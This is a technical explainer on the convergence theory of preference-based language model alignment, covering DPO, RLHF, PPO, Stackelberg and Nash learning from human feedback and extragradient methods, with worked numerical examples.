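# Convergence of gradient ascent and of min-max games in preference-based alignment of language models

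## Preference training, gradient ascent and games between two players

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. The model can already continue text and follow instructions, and developers adjust it using examples of which answers people prefer. Most methods use ordinary optimisation, in which the training program changes the model in small steps to increase a single objective, a number computed from the model and a fixed set of examples. Mathematicians have long known when such a procedure converges. A newer family of methods adds an opponent, either a second model or a deliberately unfavourable choice of examples, and trains the model to do well against it. This makes the problem a game, which the usual convergence proofs do not cover.

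### From one comparison to an objective

An annotator compares two responses to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" One attributes the color to air scattering blue light more strongly than red, and the other to the sky reflecting the ocean. The annotator marks the scattering answer as better, which adds one entry to the dataset, consisting of the prompt x, the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻.

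The language model is a policy π, a rule that gives each response y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). Training changes the policy by changing its parameters θ, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

To get from comparisons to an objective, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives every response a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and sets the probability that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ at

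σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The model predicts that two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time, and that a response whose reward is higher by 2 is preferred about 88% of the time. Because each response has a single score, the model cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such cycles arise easily. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) gives the classic example of three equal groups of annotators, each with a consistent ranking, whose pooled votes form a cycle with two-thirds majorities.

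Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward function to the comparisons and then looks for the policy that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the reference policy, normally the model before preference training, and E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they diverge, and β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text on which the fitted reward is still accurate.

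This problem has an exact solution, π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read the formula backwards. If a policy is optimal for some reward, then the policy reveals that reward: r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Put this into the Bradley–Terry model and Z(x) cancels, since both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is the margin,

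m = β log( π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ),

the policy's implied reward for the preferred response minus that for the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) maximises the average of log σ(m) over the dataset, which is the log-likelihood of the annotators' choices. It needs no separate reward model, and training requires no sampling from the policy.

The margin measures change from the reference policy, so it can be positive while the model still favours the wrong answer. Suppose π₀ gave the scattering answer probability 0.01 and the ocean answer 0.10, and training moves these to 0.03 and 0.09. With β = 0.1 the margin is about +0.12 and the objective has gone up, yet the model is still three times as likely to give the ocean answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, build on cases like this to argue that the two methods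 are equivalent only if the reference policy's bias against preferred responses is not too large. That claim seems too strong, because the substitution above works whatever the bias, and with unlimited Bradley–Terry data and a flexible enough policy both objectives have the same maximiser. Their condition determines whether that maximiser ranks the two responses correctly. It is still a useful warning that a run can converge fully on the objective and leave the wrong answer more probable than the right one.

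### What "converges" can mean

Gradient ascent repeats one update,

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η ∇J(θₜ),

where J is the objective, the gradient ∇J points in the direction in which J rises fastest, and η is the step size. To say that this "converges" may mean that the gradient shrinks to zero, that J approaches its maximum, or that the parameters approach a point. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves a version of each for descent, the mirror image of ascent, and the price goes up each time.

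For a vanishing gradient, smoothness is enough. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most L and η is no larger than 1/L, every step satisfies

J(θₜ₊₁) ≥ J(θₜ) + (η/2) ‖∇J(θₜ)‖².

If J is bounded above, these gains cannot continue indefinitely, so the gradient must approach zero. But this can also happen near a local maximum or a saddle point, where J is far below its global maximum. If J is concave, it has no separate peaks, and after t steps it is within ‖θ₀ − θ̂‖²/(2ηt) of its maximum, where θ̂ is a maximiser. A standard extra condition, strong concavity, guarantees a rate at which the parameters converge. It requires J to curve downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola of curvature μ. With η = 1/L, each step then multiplies the squared distance to the maximiser by at most 1 − μ/L. An update that shrinks the distance by a fixed factor is called a contraction.

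A single comparison shows that the slope and the objective can converge while the parameter does not. If the margin m is the only parameter, the objective is J = log σ(m). At m = 0 the objective is −0.69 and the slope is 0.5. At m = 5 both are within 0.007 of zero. Gradient ascent drives the slope to zero and J to its ceiling, while m grows without bound. This happens in practice wherever one answer always wins. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes it for mathematics problems, where a correct solution always beats an incorrect one. The implied reward difference has to go to infinity, and the fitted policy gives the rejected solution probability zero however large β is. If one annotator in five disagrees, the objective becomes 0.8 log σ(m) + 0.2 log σ(−m), which peaks at m = log 4, about 1.39, and the slope, the objective and the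 parameter all converge.

### A second player

Suppose the objective is a payoff J(π, P), where the policy π is chosen to raise the payoff and the opponent P is chosen to lower it. P may stand for another model's responses or a distribution of preference data.

Training against a fixed opponent still involves only one player and one objective. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a survey by Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), makes this point about IPO, a method that maximises the policy's win rate against a fixed comparison policy. IPO gives no assurance that the policy will do well against a stronger opponent. The difficulties start when the opponent changes in response to the policy.

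In a toy example, the policy gives either detailed or brief answers, and the opponent chooses whether patient or hurried users judge them. Each entry in the payoff matrix is the share of satisfied users.

| | Patient users | Hurried users |
|---|---|---|
| **Detailed answers** | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| **Brief answers** | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A best response is a player's optimal choice against a given choice of the other. The opponent's best response is hurried users if the policy gives detailed answers and patient users if it gives brief ones. If the policy has to commit first, its payoff is therefore 0.3 with detailed answers and 0.4 with brief answers, which are its worst-case values, V(π) = min over P of J(π, P). The policy should commit to brief answers, and the opponent then chooses patient users. This pair is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader makes the choice with the highest V and the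 follower best-responds.

If the opponent moves first, the policy gets 0.9 with detailed answers when the opponent commits to patient users, and 0.8 with brief answers when it commits to hurried ones. The opponent therefore picks hurried users, and the payoff is 0.8, twice what it was when the policy moved first. When one player maximizes a payoff and the other minimizes it, moving second never hurts, because max over π of min over P of J is at most min over P of max over π of J for any J. Moving second can hurt when the players have separate payoffs. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) gives an example in which player 1 can commit to Up, where the other player's best reply gives both players 1, or to Down, where player 1 gets 2 and the other player still gets 1. Player 1 commits to Down, and the result differs from that of simultaneous play.

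A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing only their own choice. No cell of the table qualifies, because in every cell one player would rather switch. If the players may randomise, there is an equilibrium in which the policy gives detailed answers with probability 0.4, its opponent picks patient users with probability 0.5, and the expected payoff is 0.6. Randomising also removes the advantage of moving second, as long as the follower learns only the leader's probabilities. A follower who sees the answer drawn can hold the policy to 0.4 again. Pásztor and colleagues study a game in which the follower does see the leader's answer, and without the KL penalties their leader gains nothing by randomising.

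Because a language model already randomises, the order of moves does not matter in the space of probabilities for payoffs like this one, which are averaged over both players' random choices. But training changes parameters, and as a function of parameters the payoff is generally neither concave for the leader nor convex for the follower, so the order can still matter. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives the example of the payoff sin(x + y), where one player sets x and the other sets y. Whoever moves second can bring the sum to any value, so there is no Nash equilibrium without randomising, not even a local one. By contrast, a Stackelberg equilibrium exists whenever the payoff is continuous and each player's set of allowed moves is fixed, closed and bounded.

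Knowing that an equilibrium exists does not provide a method for reaching it. Suppose the two players in the table take turns choosing their best reply to each other. Starting from detailed answers and patient users, the opponent switches to hurried users, the policy switches to brief answers, the opponent returns to patient users, the policy returns to detailed answers, and the cycle repeats. The last iterate, the policy in force when the run stops, therefore depends on when that happens, and its worst-case value is 0.3 or 0.4. The average iterate, which mixes all policies along the run, is half detailed and half brief. Its worst-case value is 0.55, slightly below the Nash equilibrium's 0.6. More cautious updates close this gap. As Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) recall in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, if both players of a zero-sum game use rules whose average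 payoff catches up with that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, their average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium. The strategies themselves may still cycle or behave chaotically.

A theorem about the average iterate usually doesn't apply to the language model that gets released. Averaging policies means averaging their probabilities, while averaging their parameters gives a different model. To deploy the average iterate exactly, a developer would have to keep the checkpoints from the whole run and draw one at random for each prompt.

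### Preference data as the opponent

One reason to train against the worst-case data instead of the data at hand is that the labels contain mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on curating preference data, had annotators relabel comparisons whose labels people had already verified. It reports that human annotators without AI tools matched the verified label 81% of the time on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones, while a language model working alone matched it 75% and 63% of the time. On safety judgements, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two of the language models it compared disagreed on 10% to 20% of samples.

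The risk is greater when a model labels its own training data. In *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start from about 2,000 human comparisons and let the policy rank its own responses to new prompts. They worry that errors in one round of labels will carry into the next. Consistent labels don't offer much protection against this. In *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, language models agreed with one another on more than 90% of comparisons, whereas human annotators agreed on nearly 80%. Together with the Skywork figures, which come from different data, this suggests that models can agree on labels that are wrong. A policy can also learn to exploit such errors. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) makes use of this by training two opposed policies to find comparisons on which an automatic evaluator may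 reverse the human preference.

Even correct labels may come from people whose preferences differ from those of the model's users. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. Relabelling cannot resolve this kind of disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends choosing annotators who reflect the diversity of the target population, which is good advice when developers know who will use the model. Otherwise, they can use an adversarial distribution as a hedge.

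The adversary needs a limit, because an unlimited one would reverse every label. A common limit is the Wasserstein ball of radius ε, which contains every distribution within (1-)Wasserstein distance ε of the dataset's distribution. The distance between two distributions is the least total movement needed to turn one into the other, where each move counts as the share of the data moved times how far it moves. Suppose half the comparisons in a dataset have margin 0 and half have margin 2. Lowering every margin of 2 to 1 gives a total movement of ½ × 1 = 0.5. Lowering all the margins by 0.5 also gives 0.5, as does moving a tenth of them by 5. With ε = 0.5, all three resulting distributions lie in the ball.

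The budget applies to the average, so a few margins can move far if the rest stay where they are. It measures how far margins move rather than how many labels are wrong. Reversing a label turns a margin of m into −m, a move of 2|m|. With ε = 0.5, the adversary can therefore reverse margin-2 comparisons amounting to an eighth of the whole dataset, while reversing comparisons at margin 0 uses none of the budget. Chu and colleagues use such a ball around the policy's margins in Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization (SGPO), which sets a policy against the worst preference distribution in the ball.

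The proof for gradient ascent depends on the inequality given earlier. Each step raises J, and because J itself doesn't change, the next step starts from the value the last one reached. In the table, the policy also improves the payoff every time it moves, from 0.3 to 0.8 and from 0.4 to 0.9, but the opponent undoes the gain each time. The proof covers one player maximizing a fixed function, so it needs a further argument when an opponent moves too.

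## One policy and fixed data: what the gradient-ascent proof for DPO uses

The convergence proof for a single policy takes a few lines of algebra, and working through them shows where an opponent would interfere.

The proof starts from the limit L on how fast the gradient of J can change, a property called L-smoothness. Along the straight line from one parameter setting v to another, u, the slope can drop below its starting value by at most L times the distance covered. Adding up these losses gives

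J(u) ≥ J(v) + ∇J(v)·(u − v) − (L/2)‖u − v‖².

Gradient ascent moves from v = θₜ to u = θₜ + η∇J(θₜ), so

J(θₜ₊₁) ≥ J(θₜ) + η(1 − Lη/2) ‖∇J(θₜ)‖².

If η is at most 1/L, the bracket is at least ½, which gives the minimum gain per step quoted earlier, (η/2)‖∇J(θₜ)‖². Now add up T steps. The intermediate values of J cancel, and the total gain cannot exceed J* − J(θ₀), where J* is the least upper bound of J. The smallest squared gradient along the run is therefore at most

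2(J* − J(θ₀)) / (ηT).

For DPO, the numerator is easy to bound because training starts at the reference policy, where every margin is zero and J = −log 2, and J cannot exceed zero. The bound then becomes 1.39/(ηT). With η = 1/L, at least one of the first 14,000·L or so steps has a gradient norm below 0.01.

The size of L depends on the network. If the gradient of a response's log-probability has norm at most B and changes at a rate of at most S, then differentiating log σ(m) twice gives L ≤ β²B² + 2βS. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so B and S can both grow with the response's length. Nobody has a useful global value of either for a large transformer.

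Getting from a small gradient to a high J takes concavity or a substitute for it. One substitute is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which for ascent reads

½‖∇J(θ)‖² ≥ μ(J* − J(θ)) for some μ > 0 and all θ.

Combining this with the ascent inequality shows that each step multiplies the shortfall J* − J by at most 1 − ημ. J may have many maximisers and need not be concave, but every point with zero gradient must be a global maximum. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026), in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, look back on a decade of using the condition and describe two limits. The constant μ can be so small that, for any realistic number of steps, this rate is slower than the ordinary 1/t rate for convex problems. The condition also cannot hold globally for standard neural network training, though local versions can, which may help explain why gradient methods work on such networks.

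### One margin, a quarter of the labels flipped

Suppose every annotator prefers y⁺, but a fault in data collection flips 25% of the labels. With the margin m as the only parameter, DPO maximises

J(m) = 0.75 log σ(m) + 0.25 log σ(−m).

The slope is 0.75 − σ(m), which is zero at m = ln 3, about 1.099. The curvature is −σ′(m), where σ′(m) = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) is never more than ¼, so L = ¼ and the largest step size the proof allows is 4. Starting from the reference policy:

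| Step | Margin m | Slope | Distance to ln 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2500 | 1.0986 |
| 1 | 1.0000 | 0.0189 | 0.0986 |
| 2 | 1.0758 | 0.0043 | 0.0228 |
| 3 | 1.0930 | 0.0011 | 0.0056 |
| 4 | 1.0972 | 0.0003 | 0.0014 |

The first step raises J from −0.693 to −0.563, a gain of 0.130, and the inequality guarantees at least 0.125. Near the peak, each step multiplies the distance to it by 1 − ησ′(ln 3) = 1 − 4 × 0.1875 = 0.25. With the smaller step size η = 1, the factor would be 0.81.

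The margin m is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training changes the odds of y⁺ against y⁻. To reach a margin of ln 3 at β = 0.1, training has to multiply those odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

Without the flipped labels, the objective is log σ(m) again, which has no maximum at any finite m. The margin m grows very slowly, reaching about 8.3 after a thousand steps and 15.2 after a million with η = 4. The PL condition also fails, because for large m the slope and the shortfall are both close to e^(−m), so the squared slope vanishes much faster than the shortfall.

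So the flipped labels make the optimisation problem better behaved but move its solution away from the correct one. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) corrects for this with a variant of DPO that models the flips. Its convergence result is local. Near the true parameters, the loss is smooth and strongly convex, and gradient descent with any step size below 2/L converges linearly, meaning the error shrinks by a fixed factor per step. The limit of 2/L is where the bracket 1 − Lη/2 above reaches zero.

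### What an opponent breaks

Besides smoothness and an upper bound, the proof requires J to be a single scalar function of θ that stays the same between steps. The update must also follow the gradient of J itself, because the term η‖∇J‖² comes from the inner product of the gradient with itself.

In practice, training already departs from the last premise. It computes the gradient on a small random batch, and if the resulting noise has variance s², the average squared gradient is only guaranteed to fall to about Lηs² with a fixed step size. Developers also don't usually take plain gradient steps. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter separately, as the default optimiser for alignment. There is some theory for such updates. Under the PL condition, Karimi and colleagues' original paper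 covered a special case of Adam that follows only the signs of the gradient.

An opponent breaks the second premise. Say that it replaces Pₜ with Pₜ₊₁ after each step of the policy. The inequality for one step survives, because P stands still while the policy moves:

J(θₜ₊₁, Pₜ) ≥ J(θₜ, Pₜ) + (η/2)‖∇J(θₜ, Pₜ)‖².

The sum over steps is what fails. The next step starts from J(θₜ₊₁, Pₜ₊₁), so the intermediate values no longer cancel, and the bound becomes

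(η/2) Σ ‖∇J(θₜ, Pₜ)‖² ≤ J(θ_T, P_T) − J(θ₀, P₀) + Σ [J(θₜ₊₁, Pₜ) − J(θₜ₊₁, Pₜ₊₁)].

The last sum is the total gain that the opponent has undone. It can grow in proportion to T, and then the bound no longer forces any gradient to be small.

In the flipped-label example, suppose the opponent can choose to flip either 25% or 75% of the labels. The policy moves to m = 1 and raises its payoff to −0.563. The opponent switches to 75%, and the payoff drops to −1.063. The policy then moves to m = −0.92 and recovers to −0.565, but the opponent switches back and the payoff drops to −1.027. Every policy step satisfies the ascent inequality, yet the run settles into jumping between margins of about 0.94 and −0.94, and the slope's magnitude never falls below 0.46. Ascent on the worst-case value V would restore a fixed objective, but this policy does not ascend V.

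### Data that come from the policy

It is tempting to conclude that any change in the data breaks the proof, and that RLHF therefore falls outside it, since the policy generates the responses on which the reward model scores it. But the RLHF objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty, is still one function of θ. Take two responses with rewards 1 and 0, and let p be the probability of the first. Without the penalty J is simply p, whatever responses the run happens to sample. The gradient takes the shifting distribution into account:

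∇J(θ) = E[ ( r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) ) ∇ log π(y|x) ],

with y drawn from the current policy. Fresh samples are needed to estimate this gradient, but they don't change J. The reward function does have to stay fixed during the run.

Unlike the DPO objective, the RLHF objective J need not be concave. For example, if p = σ(θ), then J = σ(θ), which curves upwards for negative θ. In general, gradient ascent is therefore guaranteed only to make the gradient vanish, and stronger results need special policies. The usual one is the tabular softmax, which gives each response to each prompt its own adjustable score, or logit, and makes probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the logits.

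Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, study an update for such policies in which win rates against an opponent take the place of rewards. Put a fixed reward r back, and the update becomes

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηβ)θₜ + ηβ(θ_ref + r/β),

where θ_ref holds the reference policy's logits. The solution is θ_ref + r/β, and subtracting it from both sides shows that each step multiplies the error by exactly 1 − ηβ. With β = 0.1 and η = 1, it takes 44 steps to cut the error by a factor of 100. This is a natural-gradient step, which, unlike plain gradient ascent, doesn't slow down for responses with low probability. When the opponent's policy sets the win rates, r changes between steps and so does the point towards which the update contracts.

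Large-scale RLHF often uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which takes several steps on each batch of samples. Only the first of these follows the true gradient. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, bound the error of the others by a constant R times the distance from the parameters that generated the batch. With C batches, K steps on each and exact computation of all expectations, the smallest squared gradient is at most

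2(J* − J(θ₀))/(ηCK) + η²(K − 1)(2K − 1)R²G²/6,

where G is another constant. For K = 1 this is the bound derived above. For larger K the second term does not shrink as the run gets longer, so the step size has to. Their version for sampled data adds further terms for sampling noise and for errors in estimating how good each action is.

The theorem assumes bounded rewards and leaves out the KL penalty. Döring and colleagues think the penalty could be added. This seems plausible, but it would take further argument, because the penalised reward r − β log(π/π₀) depends on θ and grows without limit as the probability of a response approaches zero. They also warn that the constants are huge and that the result is a guide to structure rather than settings.

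### Convergence results for DPO

The strongest theory for DPO on fixed data assumes a log-linear policy, with π(y|x) proportional to π₀(y|x)·exp(θ·φ(x, y)) for a fixed list of features φ. The normalising constant cancels in the margin, which becomes βθ·(φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)). DPO is then logistic regression, so its objective is concave. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) uses a strong form of concavity to conclude that any point with zero gradient is optimal.

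Strong concavity also requires θ to be bounded and the feature differences to span every direction. Even then it can be weak, because the Bradley–Terry likelihood flattens at large margins. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, confine θ to a ball of radius R and include a factor of e^(2βR) in their bounds to account for this flattening.

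For neural networks, authors tend to assume smoothness and prove only that the gradient becomes small. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026), which adds PPO-style clipping to DPO, starts its convergence proof from L-smoothness and the descent form of the inequality at the top of this page. Clipping makes the smoothness assumption questionable, because it cuts a pair's contribution to the gradient to zero once the policy has drifted too far on that pair, and L-smoothness rules out sudden jumps in the gradient.

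Online DPO collects new comparisons from the current policy as it trains. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) show how much the choice of comparisons can affect the speed of convergence. They assume a tabular softmax policy, Bradley–Terry preferences, rewards between 0 and 1 and exact gradients. Their error δ is the true reward difference between two responses minus the difference the policy implies. If training compares all pairs equally often, |δ| is at most 0.588^T after T steps. With the sampler they propose, it is at most 0.611^(2^T − 1), which is quadratic convergence. After five steps, the bounds are about 0.07 and 0.0000002.

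To first order, a pair's contribution to the gradient is σ′(m)·δ. The factor σ′(m) differs from pair to pair, so under uniform sampling no single step size can remove all the errors. The special sampler mixes uniform pairs with pairs in which the policy has made the first response more likely and the second less likely. The mixture weights each pair by 1/σ′(m), which cancels the factor. With the right step size, the first-order error then disappears, leaving a remainder proportional to δ². Newton's method works the same way. In the flipped-label example, dividing the slope by σ′(m) would bring the distance to ln 3 down to 0.0986, 0.0023 and 0.0000013 in three steps.

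Because the weights change with the policy but the update treats them as constants, these steps do not maximize one fixed function. They still converge because the same policy maximizes all the weighted objectives, under the Bradley–Terry assumption and with a policy flexible enough to match every reward difference. The quadratic rate depends on exact gradients. For noisy gradients, Shi and colleagues prove only that the error falls at a linear rate to a level proportional to the noise. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) extends the tabular analysis to stochastic steps that each use one sampled pair.

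The experiments on language models support the sampler more than the convergence rate. After three rounds on the Safe-RLHF dataset, the model trained with the sampler beat the reference model on 80.7% of test comparisons, against 78.3% for on-policy DPO and 73.3% for ordinary DPO. On a second dataset, its lead over on-policy DPO was 0.9 points, about the size of the variation between random seeds. The same reward model was used to label the training pairs and score the results.

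Kim and colleagues measure progress in rounds of data collection instead of gradient steps. In each round, the current policy generates a batch of comparisons, and the algorithm solves the DPO problem exactly on that batch. If the policies are log-linear and can represent the optimum, and the Bradley–Terry labels are accurate, the error shrinks by a fixed factor per round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. The batches must be large enough to cover responses that the starting policy rarely produces, and in the worst case the required size grows exponentially with R.

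Both results keep the reference policy fixed. If each round instead uses the previous round's policy as its reference, exact optimisation against the same reward r gives a policy proportional to π₀·exp(K·r/β) after K rounds. With β = 0.1 and a reward difference of 0.1 between two responses, the odds of the higher-reward response over the other grow by a factor of e per round, or about 22,000 over ten rounds. The sequence of policies therefore collapses onto the response with the highest reward, even though each round converges.

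Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse this kind of feedback without assuming Bradley–Terry preferences. The optimum then generally depends on which responses training compares. When the policy strongly influences both the samples and the reference policy for the next round, they prove that training can oscillate if preferences are cyclic and can collapse onto extreme policies if preferences are strongly ordered. They also identify settings with weaker feedback in which training converges. A single policy can therefore violate the proof's second premise without an opponent, by changing its own objective between rounds.

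## Two policies updated at the same time: Nash learning from human feedback

Simultaneous gradient steps already fail in a game whose players are two numbers. One player sets x to raise the payoff xy, and the other sets y to lower it. The solution, the game's only Nash equilibrium, is x = y = 0. Gradient descent-ascent with step size η gives

x′ = x + ηy,  y′ = y − ηx.

Squaring and adding the two updates gives x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²), so every step multiplies the distance to the solution by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of 1.64 in 100 steps. A smaller step size slows the growth but never stops it. The ascent proof needs a function of x and y that rises all along the path. In the limit of tiny steps, no such function exists, because the path is a circle and returns to its starting point. With finite steps, the distance from the solution is such a function, but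 its rise means that the updates are moving away from the solution.

Regularisation stops the spiral. Subtract τx²/2 from the payoff and add τy²/2, so that each player pays for moving away from zero. The update becomes

x′ = (1 − ητ)x + ηy,  y′ = (1 − ητ)y − ηx,

and each step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − ητ)² + η². This is below one exactly when η < 2τ/(1 + τ²). For a single player, smoothness alone determined the safe step size. Here the gradients change at a rate of √(1 + τ²), which is close to 1 for any small τ, yet the limit on η is 0.198 at τ = 0.1 and 0.02 at τ = 0.01. Progress is slow too. The best step size, τ/(1 + τ²), multiplies the distance by 1/√(1 + τ²), or 0.995 at τ = 0.1, and needs 926 steps to cut it by a factor of 100.

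The penalty leaves the solution unchanged only because it is centred on that solution. If the first player's penalty is centred at x = 1 instead, the solution at τ = 0.1 shifts to about (0.01, −0.10). Unequal step sizes are another remedy, with a separate theory.

### Preferences that form a cycle

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) formulates preference training as a game of this kind. Let J(π, π′) be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. The goal of Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) is to find the policy π that maximises the minimum of J(π, π′) over all opponents π′. Since J(π, π′) and J(π′, π) sum to one, the two players face the same problem, and an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy. Neither player sees the other's response, unlike in Pásztor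 and colleagues' game. The win rates come from a preference model that takes both responses as input together, so they need not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose 40% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. Each entry below is the share of annotators who prefer the row's response to the column's.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
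|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| **B** | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| **C** | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so a policy that always gives the same response loses to one of the others. Its worst-case value is 0.40 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.25 for C. To avoid this, the policy has to mix the responses so that none of them beats it. Let their probabilities be a, b and c. Response A wins exactly half the time against the mixture if 0.15b = 0.10c, and B does if 0.25c = 0.15a. These conditions give c = 0.6a and b = 0.4a. Because the probabilities sum to one, the Nash mixture is (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). C also wins exactly half the time against this mixture, so the mixture's worst-case value is 0.5.

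If the data compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their average win rate against the other two, which is 52.5% for A, 55% for B and 42.5% for C. Maximising this reward without a KL penalty means always answering B, the response with the lowest probability in the Nash mixture. This choice is also fragile, because moving two percentage points of annotators from the second ranking to the first gives A the highest reward instead. The same change only moves the Nash mixture to (0.5, 0.16, 0.34).

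Munos and colleagues use a similar three-type example to argue that the equilibrium better reflects the diversity of people's preferences. The equilibrium does give all three responses some probability, but not in proportion to their support. B is the favourite of 35% of annotators but is chosen 20% of the time, while C is the favourite of 25% and is chosen 30% of the time. The difference in stability is also smaller when RLHF includes its usual KL penalty, because the RLHF policy then changes smoothly with the rewards.

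The obvious way to find the equilibrium is self-play, in which the policy trains against itself. A standard version, multiplicative weights, raises each response's probability according to its win rate against the current policy:

πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) · exp(ηJ(y, πₜ)) / Zₜ.

Let π* be the Nash mixture. Taking logarithms and averaging over π* gives

KL(π* ‖ πₜ₊₁) − KL(π* ‖ πₜ) = log Zₜ − ηJ(π*, πₜ).

In the example, J(π*, πₜ) = ½ because π* ties with every response. By Jensen's inequality, log Zₜ is at least ηJ(πₜ, πₜ), which equals η/2. The divergence from the Nash mixture therefore never falls, and it rises whenever some responses do better than others against the current policy. The policy spirals outward, as in the xy game. The average iterate still converges, with an error of order 1/√T if the step size is suited to the run length T.

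### Mixing in the reference policy, and looking ahead

NLHF methods usually add the KL penalty of RLHF to both sides, so that the payoff becomes

J(π, π′) − β KL(π ‖ π₀) + β KL(π′ ‖ π₀).

This game has a single equilibrium, π_β, which generally differs from the original one. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium mixture in the example moves from (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) to about (0.44, 0.32, 0.24), and response A beats the new mixture 52.5% of the time.

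Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, starts each step by pulling the policy towards the reference. It forms π̃ₜ, proportional to πₜ^(1−ηβ)·π₀^(ηβ), and then takes a multiplicative-weights step from π̃ₜ against π̃ₜ. Three facts show why this converges:

1. The pull satisfies KL(π_β ‖ π̃ₜ) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π_β ‖ πₜ) + ηβD, where D = KL(π_β ‖ π₀) − KL(π̃ₜ ‖ π₀).
2. The multiplicative step adds at most η(½ − J(π_β, π̃ₜ)) + η²/8 to the divergence.
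3. Because π_β is the equilibrium of the penalised game, ½ − J(π_β, π̃ₜ) ≤ −βD.

The terms in D cancel when these are added, leaving

KL(π_β ‖ πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π_β ‖ πₜ) + η²/8.

The cancellation depends on the opponent being π̃ₜ. Against πₜ itself, the third line would contain the divergence of a different policy.

The published theorem has 2η² in place of η²/8. With a constant step size, the policy therefore converges quickly to a neighbourhood of π_β and stays there. Getting closer requires shrinking the step size. With ηₜ = 2/(β(t + 2)), the theorem bounds the divergence of the last iterate by 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.001 takes about 800,000 updates, or 50,000 if the term is η²/8.

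Extragradient methods avoid the η² term by looking ahead. Each player takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and applies that gradient from the original point. In the xy game this gives

x′ = (1 − η²)x + ηy,  y′ = (1 − η²)y − ηx,

and the squared distance changes by a factor of 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below one for any η between 0 and 1. After 100 steps at η = 0.1, the distance is 0.61 times its initial value, without any regularisation.

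EGPO, the algorithm of Zhou and colleagues, applies this to the penalised preference game. The update given earlier for a fixed reward contracts towards θ_ref + r/β. Here r is the vector of win rates against the current policy, so the target moves. EGPO first computes a trial policy from the current win rates, then repeats the update from the same starting point with the win rates against the trial policy. With exact win rates, the last iterate satisfies

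KL(π_β ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T · KL(π_β ‖ π₀),

if the run starts at the reference and η is at most 1/(β + 2|Y| + 1), where |Y| is the number of possible responses. In the three-response example this guarantees a divergence of 0.001 after about 240 updates, each of which evaluates the win rates twice. Noisy estimates of the win rates leave the rate unchanged but add a constant proportional to the noise variance divided by β.

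The dependence on |Y| is harmless when there are three responses, but it makes the permitted step size too small to be practical for a language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows nearly 10⁴⁷ ten-token responses, so the largest permitted step size is about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The theorem explains why looking ahead works, but it gives no useful estimate of how long a language model needs to train.

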